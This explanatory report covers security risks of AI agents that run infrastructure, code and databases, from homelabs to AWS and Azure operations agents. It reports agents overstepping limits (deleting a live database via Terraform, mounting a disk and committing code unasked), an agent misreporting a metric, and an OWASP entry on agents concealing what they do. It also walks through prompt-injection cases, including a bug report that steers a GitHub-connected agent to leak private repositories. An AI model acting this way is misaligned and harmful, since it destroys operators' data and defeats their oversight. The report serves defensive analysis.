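# Security risks of AI agents that manage infrastructure, code and databases in homelabs and companies

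## What is an AI agent that runs systems, and what is it connected to?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use, acts through them and reads the results. Companies use agents to investigate outages, review and write code, query databases and repair servers. Some people also use them to manage their home servers. Agents have the same kinds of permissions as the people who used to do this work. An agent can therefore cause the same damage as a careless or deceived administrator, and much of what it reads while working comes from strangers.

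The language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the program around it carries out the request and returns the result as text. This is called a tool call, and it might run a shell command that lists the files on a disk. A chatbot and an agent may use the same model but differ in what the surrounding program can run.

To act on another system, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its right to act. A credential's scope is what it permits the agent to do. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an agent with the "Contributor" role on a group of resources can manage everything in that group, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*. The principle of least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advised in late 2025 that an agent's permissions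 should exclude Amazon's database service if the application does not use it.

Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Controlling my homelab with Claude Code and custom MCP servers* describes four that Tarasiński built for his homelab, the servers and network equipment he runs at home. They cover domain names, logins, containers (isolated packages that each hold one program) and virtual machines. When he wanted a PDF tool on his network, he asked for it in one sentence. The agent wrote the configuration, registered the address and proposed the change, then started the service after he had merged it. He can also set each MCP server to read-only, which keeps tools that change things off the list given to the model.

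Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in files that a tool such as Terraform uses to create, change or delete them. If someone removes a database's entry from the file and runs the tool, the tool deletes the database. An agent that can only edit text files may therefore still be able to change machines. In Tarasiński's homelab, a merged edit is sent to the right server automatically. Such files can now also define the agents themselves. AWS's *Document history* lists instructions, added in September 2026, for creating a custom agent and its schedule with Terraform.

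Engineers separate production, the live system that users depend on, from staging, the copy where they test changes. A shop takes orders on production while its developers try a new checkout page on staging. The two often look identical to a program apart from a name or an address.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent follows as an instruction. For example, an agent that sorts email might open a message telling it to forward the latest invoice, and forward it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "indirect" only when the instruction is in outside content such as a web page, a code repository or the output of a tool. It notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A system's attack surface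 is all the points where an outsider could influence it or take something from it. For an agent, that includes anything outsiders can write that the agent will later read.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a monitoring program sends an alert at night that a production web server's disk is 95% full. An agent might deal with it like this.

1. **The alert arrives.** The agent reads the server's name, the measurement and the time. It needs permission to receive alerts and usually to mark them as acknowledged, which already changes a record in another system.
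2. **It looks for the cause.** It lists the largest directories, reads the newest log lines and finds that one program has written 60 gigabytes of error messages since midnight. Read access to the server is enough for this. Some of those log lines may contain words that outsiders supplied, such as the name of a file that somebody uploaded.
3. **It chooses a fix.** The model now has the alert, the logs, the operator's standing instructions and perhaps notes from earlier incidents. It could delete old logs, enlarge the disk or restart the faulty program. Choosing needs no credential, because so far the model is only producing text.
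4. **It asks, if the operator requires that.** A confirmation is a pause in which a person must approve an agent's action before it runs. The person sees the proposed action and the agent's summary of the evidence, and has to decide whether to trust the summary or look at the logs too.
5. **It runs the fix.** Say the choice was to delete last month's logs. The agent now uses a credential with write access. If the scope of that credential is the log directory, a mistake in the command can cost some logs; if it is the whole disk, the same mistake can cost anything on it.
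6. **It checks and reports.** The agent reads the disk's level again, finds it at 61%, posts a message to the team and closes the alert. For this it needs read access once more, along with the right to post and to close.

After each tool call, the result goes back to the model, which picks the next call. This cycle is called the agent loop. Microsoft illustrates its own product with a similar incident. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory is at 94% and has been rising for two hours, sees no recent release that could explain it, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same problem in January. It proposes a restart, a person approves, memory falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. Nobody in the example finds out why memory keeps filling up. The final check covers the metric that triggered the alert, and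 an agent can lower that metric without fixing the fault.

### Gilfoyle, an agent in a homelab

In *Meet Gilfoyle*, Mario, a network security engineer, describes a private deployment in unusual detail. His homelab runs 47 virtual machines and containers on four computers. His existing alerts reached him only after something had broken, so he wanted an agent that would check the whole system around the clock. The agent, Gilfoyle, has 34 tools across 11 services, including the virtual machines, domain name servers, backups, central logs and firewall. Four times a day, it runs ten checks and posts the results to the chat service Discord, with a limit of 30 tool calls per round. Most reports are a few lines long and list no problems. In April, Gilfoyle found a chat bot that had crashed and restarted 71 times, and offered three options for dealing with it.

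By default, Gilfoyle only reads. Mario defined four levels of trust, modelled on how organisations bring in new administrators, and Gilfoyle is still at the lowest, "Observer". It may investigate and recommend, but it needs his explicit approval before it changes a container. Its instructions also forbid it from ever deleting a machine. Those instructions are text that the model reads, and Mario does not want to depend on them. He writes that security should be "structural, not behavioral", so that if Gilfoyle were deceived, it could at worst read data and post to Discord, but not restart a service.

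His own description of the set-up does not fully support that. Gilfoyle's key grants read access plus two kinds of write: restarting a virtual machine or container, and running a task in Semaphore, a program that executes stored automation jobs. Restarting a container restarts whatever runs inside it, and a stored job can do whatever its author wrote into it. The safeguard for these two actions is the approval procedure. The tools return a preview unless the call contains a confirmation parameter, which Gilfoyle is supposed to add only after Mario agrees.

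The homelab is also less "read-only" than it seems. Gilfoyle checks Mario's Gmail account every five minutes, sorts the messages and marks spam as read, so anyone who knows Mario's address can send it text. Its reports can lead to changes, because a second agent may carry out a repair once Mario approves it. After the main domain name server failed in April, Mario replied "1" to Gilfoyle's report, and a bot running Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code restarted the service.

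Those reports can be wrong. Three weeks in, Gilfoyle warned that a database server had used 96.6% of its file descriptors (the slots a system has for open files and connections) and proposed restarting the database. The true figure was 3.71%. Mario concludes that the agent had mistaken the free share for the used share, which nearly fits, since the free share would have been 96.29%. Other readings available to the agent suggested that nothing was wrong, as no alerts were firing, the logs held no errors, and the database had 9 of a possible 100 connections open. The restart needed a person's consent and Mario had the claim checked first, so the mistake led only to 15 minutes of investigation.

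### What the cloud providers' agents may do

The large cloud companies sell agents for the same work on a much bigger scale. Amazon's is the AWS Ops Agent, which was called the DevOps Agent until recently. AWS says it starts investigating when an alert comes in and reviews code changes before release. Customers can also build their own agents on it and schedule them, for example to report on slow database queries each day. The Ops Agent connects to monitoring products, code hosts such as GitHub, ticketing systems and chat, and to other tools through MCP servers. Other agents can also call it.

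For its first months, this agent could only inspect systems, and in late 2025 AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, AWS documented "directed actions", which are changes that an operator asks the agent to make. In November the company extended them to outside services including GitHub and PagerDuty, and on 2 December it added repair plans that run one stage at a time and that the operator can stop or roll back. In the current version, the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

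Shortly after the August release, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) tested how the permissions behind that promise work. The agent's ready-made role allows every action on every resource except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities and credentials. AWS treats this role as an upper limit. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation on those resources, and AWS keeps a list of the operations eligible for these credentials. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources, alter the limits on its own permissions, or start a server that has a role with its own permissions.

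Takayama tested the agent on two staged faults. The first was a removed firewall rule, which stopped an application from reaching its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a plan that looked correct, but it could not carry out the plan. The role allowed it to add the rule, but that action was not on AWS's list. The second fault was a missing network route. After Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route and the application recovered.

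Microsoft's counterpart, the Azure SRE Agent (for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running), can do more and leaves more to the customer. It can run almost any command that a person could run through Azure's command line. Microsoft's examples include granting roles, which AWS's ready-made role blocks. The agent won't run commands that delete or remove things, or any commands for the service that stores keys and passwords. A new agent has read-only access until somebody gives it more. If it lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to lend it theirs for that command, so it may at times have as much access as the administrator.

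A setting determines whether the agent must ask before it acts. In review mode, the agent proposes an action and a person must approve it. In autonomous mode, the agent acts and then reports what it did. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without confirmation, unless the customer adds other controls.

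In the March 2026 version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, new incident response plans started in review mode, and a global setting, also on review, limited the autonomy of everything below it. By June, Microsoft had made autonomous mode the default for those plans, as it already was for scheduled tasks, and the global setting applied only where nobody had chosen a mode. Microsoft still recommends on the same page using review mode for production incidents and watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before loosening any restrictions. The default for incident plans therefore conflicts with Microsoft's advice for production, though this matters only once the agent has write permission.

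### How widely companies use them

The most concrete figures for 2026 come from Microsoft's reports on its own use of agents. In March it reported more than 1,300 agents running across its services, with over 35,000 incidents mitigated. By August, according to Microsoft (2026), the count was over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents processed, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the March report counts agents and incidents mitigated, while the August report counts services and incidents processed. The "up to 50%" figure is also a best case rather than an average.

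AWS publishes customer stories instead of totals. The customers include United Airlines, Capital One, Western Governors University and T-Mobile, which describes its use as a pilot. The university says the agent helped cut one disruption from an estimated two hours to 28 minutes. These customers praise the agent for finding the causes of problems, but none describes letting it make repairs.

All of this evidence comes from sellers describing themselves or customers they picked. It shows that very large organisations use operations agents on live systems, but not what share of companies use one, or what share of those let it change anything. Microsoft's totals also exclude coding and database work.

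## Which decisions have passed from people to agents?

Running a computer system involves many small decisions. People used to make them with some check, such as a colleague reading the change or a tool listing what it was about to delete and waiting for confirmation. An agent can now make these decisions in the middle of a task. The second column of the table describes common practice in companies. In a homelab, one person usually made all these decisions, and the only check was that person's caution.

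| Decision | Who made it before, and with what check | What the agent now does | Which check can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a job runs | An administrator set a timetable that colleagues could read and object to | Carries out scheduled tasks, and may start a stored job when an investigation seems to call for it | Somebody noticing that the job clashes with a backup or a release |
| Which alert matters | The engineer on call read the alerts, knowing what else was happening that day | Sorts and investigates alerts, and closes some | A person looking at an alert that the agent dismissed |
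| Which fix to try | The engineer followed a runbook, a list of steps that the team had agreed on | Chooses a fix from the evidence it has collected | The team's agreement on the fix beforehand |
| What a query may touch | A developer wrote the query, and a database administrator decided which data the developer could reach | Writes and runs queries with whatever access its credential gives | Someone reading the query before it runs on live data |
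| Whether to merge code (add it to the shared version) | A second developer read the change first | Writes the change, often reviews it and occasionally merges it | A reading by someone who neither wrote nor ordered the change |
| Whether to apply an infrastructure change | An engineer read the tool's preview of what it would create, change and delete | Edits the files, runs the preview and can apply the result | A person reading the list of deletions |
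| What size of server to buy | An engineer compared sizes and prices, and whoever held the budget agreed | Picks a size while writing the set-up commands | Comparing the price with the need |

Companies automated some of this work with scripts long before they had agents. A script runs the same commands every time, so a team can review it once. Microsoft advertises that its agent examines the evidence before acting, so the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and a larger server in another. This helps when the usual fix is wrong, but it also means that nobody can review the agent's choice before the incident happens.

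### The $2,400 database

A badly chosen server size is easy to overlook because nothing breaks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case from a user's public bug report. A developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a development dataset of 35 megabytes, about the size of ten phone photos. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated some other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

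Six months at $375 is $2,250, so the database accounts for nearly the whole bill. The agent appeared to have completed the task, and no failed test or outage revealed the mistake. A person choosing from a price list would probably have seen the monthly cost next to the size. A spending alert could also have exposed the problem in the first month.

Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures in public bug reports on coding tools, and only 2 of them involved buying too much capacity. That count can't show how often agents overspend, because people report the failures they notice, and an oversized database can run for months before anyone notices.

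### Three degrees of delegation

For any of these decisions, an operator can have the agent propose an action for a person to carry out, let it act after confirmation, or let it act alone. Suppose a team wants to turn on disk encryption for a production database it manages with Terraform. For some cloud databases, Terraform can do this only by deleting the database and creating an empty one, and its preview lists the deletion.

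If the agent only proposes changes, it edits the file and explains the edit. An engineer runs the preview, sees the deletion and doesn't apply the change. The agent needs no credential for the cloud account, so it can't delete the database even if it is wrong or deceived. This protection depends on a person starting Terraform. Where a merged edit goes live automatically, as in Tarasiński's homelab, whoever merges the edit also applies the change.

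If the agent acts after confirmation, it runs the preview, tells the engineer that it is ready to encrypt the main database, and asks whether to go ahead. The engineer will see the deletion if they open the preview, but may miss it if they read only the agent's summary. Once the engineer approves, the agent applies the change with its own credential.

If the agent acts alone, it reads the preview, judges whether the deletion is acceptable, applies the change and reports afterwards, when the database is already gone. In Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), a developer whose agent deleted a live site through Terraform says that letting it work end to end had removed the safety checks. The article also describes an outage at AWS that followed changes engineers had let Amazon's Kiro tool make. Amazon attributes the outage to user error.

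The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability, so a more capable model does not have to get more freedom. Operators can also take freedom back. In *Using OpenCode as a SysAdmin*, a homelab owner describes giving the coding agent OpenCode remote access to a home server. The owner first had to stop it from mounting a disk during what was meant to be an inspection. Later, while helping to move the server to new software, the agent committed a batch of documentation changes without asking, and the owner interrupted it before it could push them to the remote repository. No harm followed, but in some projects a push triggers a release. Afterwards the agent proposed commands, and the owner ran them by hand and pasted back the output.

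### How much people still decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest measurement of who makes these decisions, covers about 400,000 Claude Code coding sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model attributed each meaningful decision in the sessions to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what commands to run. The execution figure matters more for security, because a command can delete data even when the plan is sensible.

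Over the same months, the share of sessions spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person, which it says make up a substantial share of use, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all use than in the sessions it studied.

Agents rarely make the final decision to merge code. GitHub's public records show who reviewed and merged each pull request (a proposed change to shared code). *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated approver in only 0.24% of merged pull requests. In most of those, a person had completed a review before a bot carried out the merge.

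Code review before a merge has changed more. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review, people alone reviewed 8%, and both took part in the rest. Agents alone also reviewed 53% of the reviewed pull requests that people had written in the same projects, so the shift extends to human-written code. These figures miss people who read a change without leaving a comment.

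Often no second person is involved in the decision to merge. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 78% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 58% of merged human ones. Automated accounts rarely merge pull requests, so in most cases the submitter is probably the person who gave the agent the task. That person has a reason to want the change and may not have read it.

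Agents' pull requests for infrastructure files can also be much longer than people's. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), the median was 71 lines for human pull requests and 302 for agent pull requests that did not disclose the agent's involvement. A reviewer who wants to check these agent requests as closely as human ones therefore has about four times as much to read. Within the same project, they were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human requests, although their merge rate across all projects was higher (87% compared with 79%).

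### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user had allowed it in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. The gap suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them. It doesn't measure inattention, though, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a plan just because another approach seems better.

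The 97% also excludes actions that ran without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic gives no sample size for these figures. It published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

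Users hand more decisions to agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed, which works only while they are watching. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they had never wanted.

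Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when someone has to answer many similar requests. Reading each one takes time, and the answer is nearly always yes. The rare dangerous command appears in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported and may understate carelessness. An experiment by Anthropic also found a decline, with paid testers stopping about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session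 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue also affects developers who are otherwise careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

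Anthropic has responded by asking users to confirm fewer actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user or the company has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a model checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

### Why people delegate anyway

The most obvious reason to let agents act without approval is to save time. An agent that stops for approval can't work through the night, and its user can't do much else while it runs. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes keeping three or four sessions going at once and checking on them when necessary. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive to begin with, and a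 pull request is not always useful work.

Outages need a quick response, and Microsoft makes the case for agents by describing an engineer who, at 3 a.m., copies queries from a runbook and compares five tools. The work needs no creativity, and a tired person easily skips a step. Microsoft sells such an agent, but its description of the manual work is fair, and any comparison should count the tired engineer's mistakes as well as the agent's.

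Agents do some work that would otherwise not get done. The homelab owner who used OpenCode got a written description of the server's disks, network and services within minutes, which had never been done before. Delegation also lets people take on technical work outside their own field. In Anthropic's sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. But people who can't write a command themselves may not be able to judge an agent's request to run it.

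Delegated work still takes effort to supervise. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. How much freedom they gave an agent depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. Two people in the same company may therefore supervise the same kind of task quite differently unless the company sets a rule.

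People agree more about production. In the same survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Kai goes back to approving each step when the work touches other teams. Anthropic made automatic approval the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

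## How does delegated control enlarge the attack surface?

The attack surface of a server that people run by hand includes its login page, flaws in its software and staff who might fall for a trick. An agent adds to that attack surface. Text that the agent reads can work as an instruction, and whoever steers the agent can use its permissions. Add-ons that its owner installs become trusted parts of the agent, and the program around the model has flaws too.

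### Text that works as an instruction

The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a log file all reach the model as one sequence of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

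An agent that runs systems reads text from strangers that an administrator would hardly think of as messages. Bug reports, support tickets and database rows that customers fill in can carry instructions, like the uploaded file's name in the disk alert. An administrator who found a request for a password in a log would be suspicious, but an agent might comply.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an injected instruction can persist in an agent's stored memory, so it can take effect later. This matters for operations agents because they keep notes on past incidents. If a stranger's words had got into the January note that Microsoft's agent relied on, they could have influenced a repair months later.

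### The confused deputy

An injected instruction can do only what the agent's credentials permit, but that is usually far more than the attacker could do alone. An agent that follows such an instruction is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that holds permissions for one purpose and is tricked into using them for another. The problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

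Tymshare's customers used a shared compiler and could choose the file where it wrote debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics for Tymshare in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

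Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe when the engineers added the extra permission. Tymshare then gave programs a way to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

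An agent can have many more sources of authority than the compiler did, and it may take a whole plan from a stranger, whereas the compiler took only a file name. Red Hat describes a weakness found in May 2025 in agents that used GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts a bug report containing instructions on a public project. When the project's owner asks an agent to check the open reports, the agent follows those instructions. It uses its credential to collect data from the owner's private projects, which the stranger can't access, and publishes it in a public pull request. Red Hat attributes the weakness to the agent's trust in outside text and to overly broad permissions, rather than to an ordinary bug in the server's code.

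An agent can become a confused deputy, using its access on behalf of someone who lacks that access, even without an injected instruction. Suppose a company's chat agent answers all employees' questions using one database credential that can read the payroll table. An employee who asks for a colleague's salary may get it, even though the employee's own account can't read the table, because the database checks only the agent's permissions.

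### Credentials that agents inherit or find

OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, runs with all the rights of the user who starts it. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), this gives it access to the shell, files, browser, messaging apps, and stored passwords and keys. If the user's cloud login is saved on the machine, an agent asked to correct a typo can also reach the cloud account. A person with the same access and task would have no reason to open that account, but an agent might, because of something it read or because its own reasoning led it to.

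*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 reported incidents in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. It attributed 27 to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a serious step for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. In one example, coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. The accounts had permission to publish, and no injected instruction was involved. By contrast, AWS's temporary credentials each allow only a single approved operation.

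Long-lived tokens add to the danger because a thief can still use them long after the task that needed them has ended. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company retested leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier, so the owners had disabled very few during that year.

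Many of these tokens are in ordinary files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines it reached. The company found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places on 6,943 compromised machines. That is an average of about nine copies of each secret, so deleting a token from one file would often leave other copies behind. Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and release software automatically, so securing developers' laptops would not have been enough.

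Connecting an agent to its tools creates more files that may contain keys. To add an MCP server, the user usually writes an entry in a configuration file, and popular set-up guides recommend putting the key directly into it. If the user later publishes the project, they may publish the key too. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. More may be valid, because GitGuardian can't test every type of credential automatically.

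These are a small part of all the credentials that leak. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and up from about 11 million in 2021. The 2025 increase came from more code being published, since the number of public commits grew by 43% and there were slightly fewer secrets per commit than in 2024.

Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, about twice the 1.5% rate across all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since people decide what to accept and publish. The projects may also differ, and one that connects to many AI services has more keys to leak.

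A company may create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so that an agent can run backups at night. When an employee leaves, the company closes that employee's own account but may forget the service account the employee set up. GitGuardian recommends that security teams find out which of these accounts exist, who owns them and what they can access. An agent that uses a forgotten account keeps its access until someone reviews the account.

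### Components that stay trusted after installation

Users extend agents with MCP servers, extensions and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts). Third parties usually write these components, and the agent treats them as part of its own tooling once the user installs them.

A malicious component can harm its user through its code, which may read files or send them elsewhere, or through its description. An MCP server gives the model a description of each tool so that the model knows when to use it, but the description can also contain malicious instructions. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for manipulated descriptions, tools whose names imitate those of another server, and servers that have changed since an earlier check. Such changes matter because a user who approved the first version has usually not read the second,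 and the agent goes on using the tool.

Wang and colleagues attributed 21 of their 199 incidents to components that were malicious or that changed after approval. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have found more than 300 malicious skills in public collections.

Legitimate components can also have security flaws. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server lets a user restrict an agent to chosen folders. Red Hat describes two flaws in how the server checked file locations, which allowed access to other files and potentially let an attacker run programs on the computer. Anthropic has released corrected versions, but until users installed them, an attacker could get around the folder restrictions they had set.

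### Flaws in the program around the model

Even a model that refuses every dangerous request depends on the program that assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. An ordinary bug in that program can expose everything the agent can reach, because all the program's parts run with the same permissions. Zhang and colleagues audited this layer in OpenClaw. They collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 whose faulty source code they could recover in a form their tools could scan. The advisories rated 12 of these flaws critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

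The audit sorts the flaws by the check that was missing:

- **Prompt handling:** outside text gets into the model's instructions or memory unchecked.
- **Tool execution:** the program passes an unsafe value to the shell or loads an unsafe skill.
- **Isolation:** a tool can reach files or systems outside its intended limits.
- **Network communication:** the program sends a request to the wrong place or writes a secret into a log.
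- **Authorisation:** the program does not check whether the person or program making a request may do so.

The most common type of flaw, with 77 advisories, was a faulty permission check. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, but in an agent it may give an outsider control of the shell and the stored passwords. In one advisory, the program copied the name of its working folder into its instructions to the model, so whoever chose the name could add to those instructions.

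Standard code scanners missed most of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used ones, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the 217 advisories published from April onwards. Semgrep detected 21.7%, CodeQL 13.8%, and the two together 31.3%. After the researchers added rules based on the earlier advisories, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%. The test was generous, since any warning in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection, even if it concerned something else. When the researchers ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code, each scanner produced about 3,500 warnings. They checked 50 by hand and found that 6 were correct.

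All these numbers describe one program. A long list of advisories can also mean that many people are looking for flaws and the project publishes what they find, so an agent with few advisories isn't necessarily safer. The advisories do show that operators have to update the agent's own software as promptly as the servers it manages. If an agent is reachable from the internet, an outsider may be able to exploit such a flaw without getting the model to read anything.

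### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody can reliably stop a model from following injected instructions, so one well-known proposal limits what an agent can combine. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

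The third condition is easy to meet by accident. Willison counts loading a web image or showing the user a link, because a web address can carry stolen data. Gilfoyle, the homelab agent, reads Mario's email and system logs and posts reports to Discord. Even if only Mario can see those reports, a link in one of them could send private data to an attacker if he clicked it.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that deletes a server on a stranger's instructions has sent nothing out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition. It names three properties:

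- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's example is an agent that manages email. Its developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. They could run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or they could require a person to approve each message to a new recipient, which restricts C. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

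Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of changes under C and called the rule the best practical advice available. He also discusses a study in which researchers attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks until they worked. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, which supports restricting the agent rather than relying on a filter.

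Willison later objected that the rule treats A and C together as safe when B is absent, although an agent that takes in a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Whether the rule catches such an agent depends largely on what counts as a sensitive system. An operator might not consider a staging server sensitive, but a stranger could still get an agent to wipe it, and the team would lose a day's work.

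Meta says the rule also does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and should supplement least privilege, not replace it. One of Meta's approved designs is an internal coding agent that can change production systems with little human involvement, provided that it reads only trusted material. This design satisfies the rule because it has B and C without A, but a simple error, such as running a command on production instead of staging, could destroy live data.

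### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software risks, published a broader list of ten risks in December 2025. It says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The table follows the summary in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The last column is an interpretation and not part of OWASP's list.

| Risk | What happens | Possible without an attacker? |
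|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | No |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Yes, after an unclear request |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended scope with credentials it has inherited or found | Yes |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A component of the agent is malicious or compromised | Rarely |
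| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run harmful code | Yes, if the agent writes the code itself |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile stored text changes later behaviour | Rarely |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | A forged message misdirects other agents | No |
| 8. Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems | Yes |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | Yes, if the agent is simply wrong |
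| 10. Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own course or conceals what it does | Yes |

OWASP's list of AI agent risks includes some that can cause harm without an attacker. Microsoft's summary names ambiguous instructions as one cause of tool misuse, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the third risk as partly unintentional. OWASP's separate 2026 list for applications built on language models also ranks "excessive agency" third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

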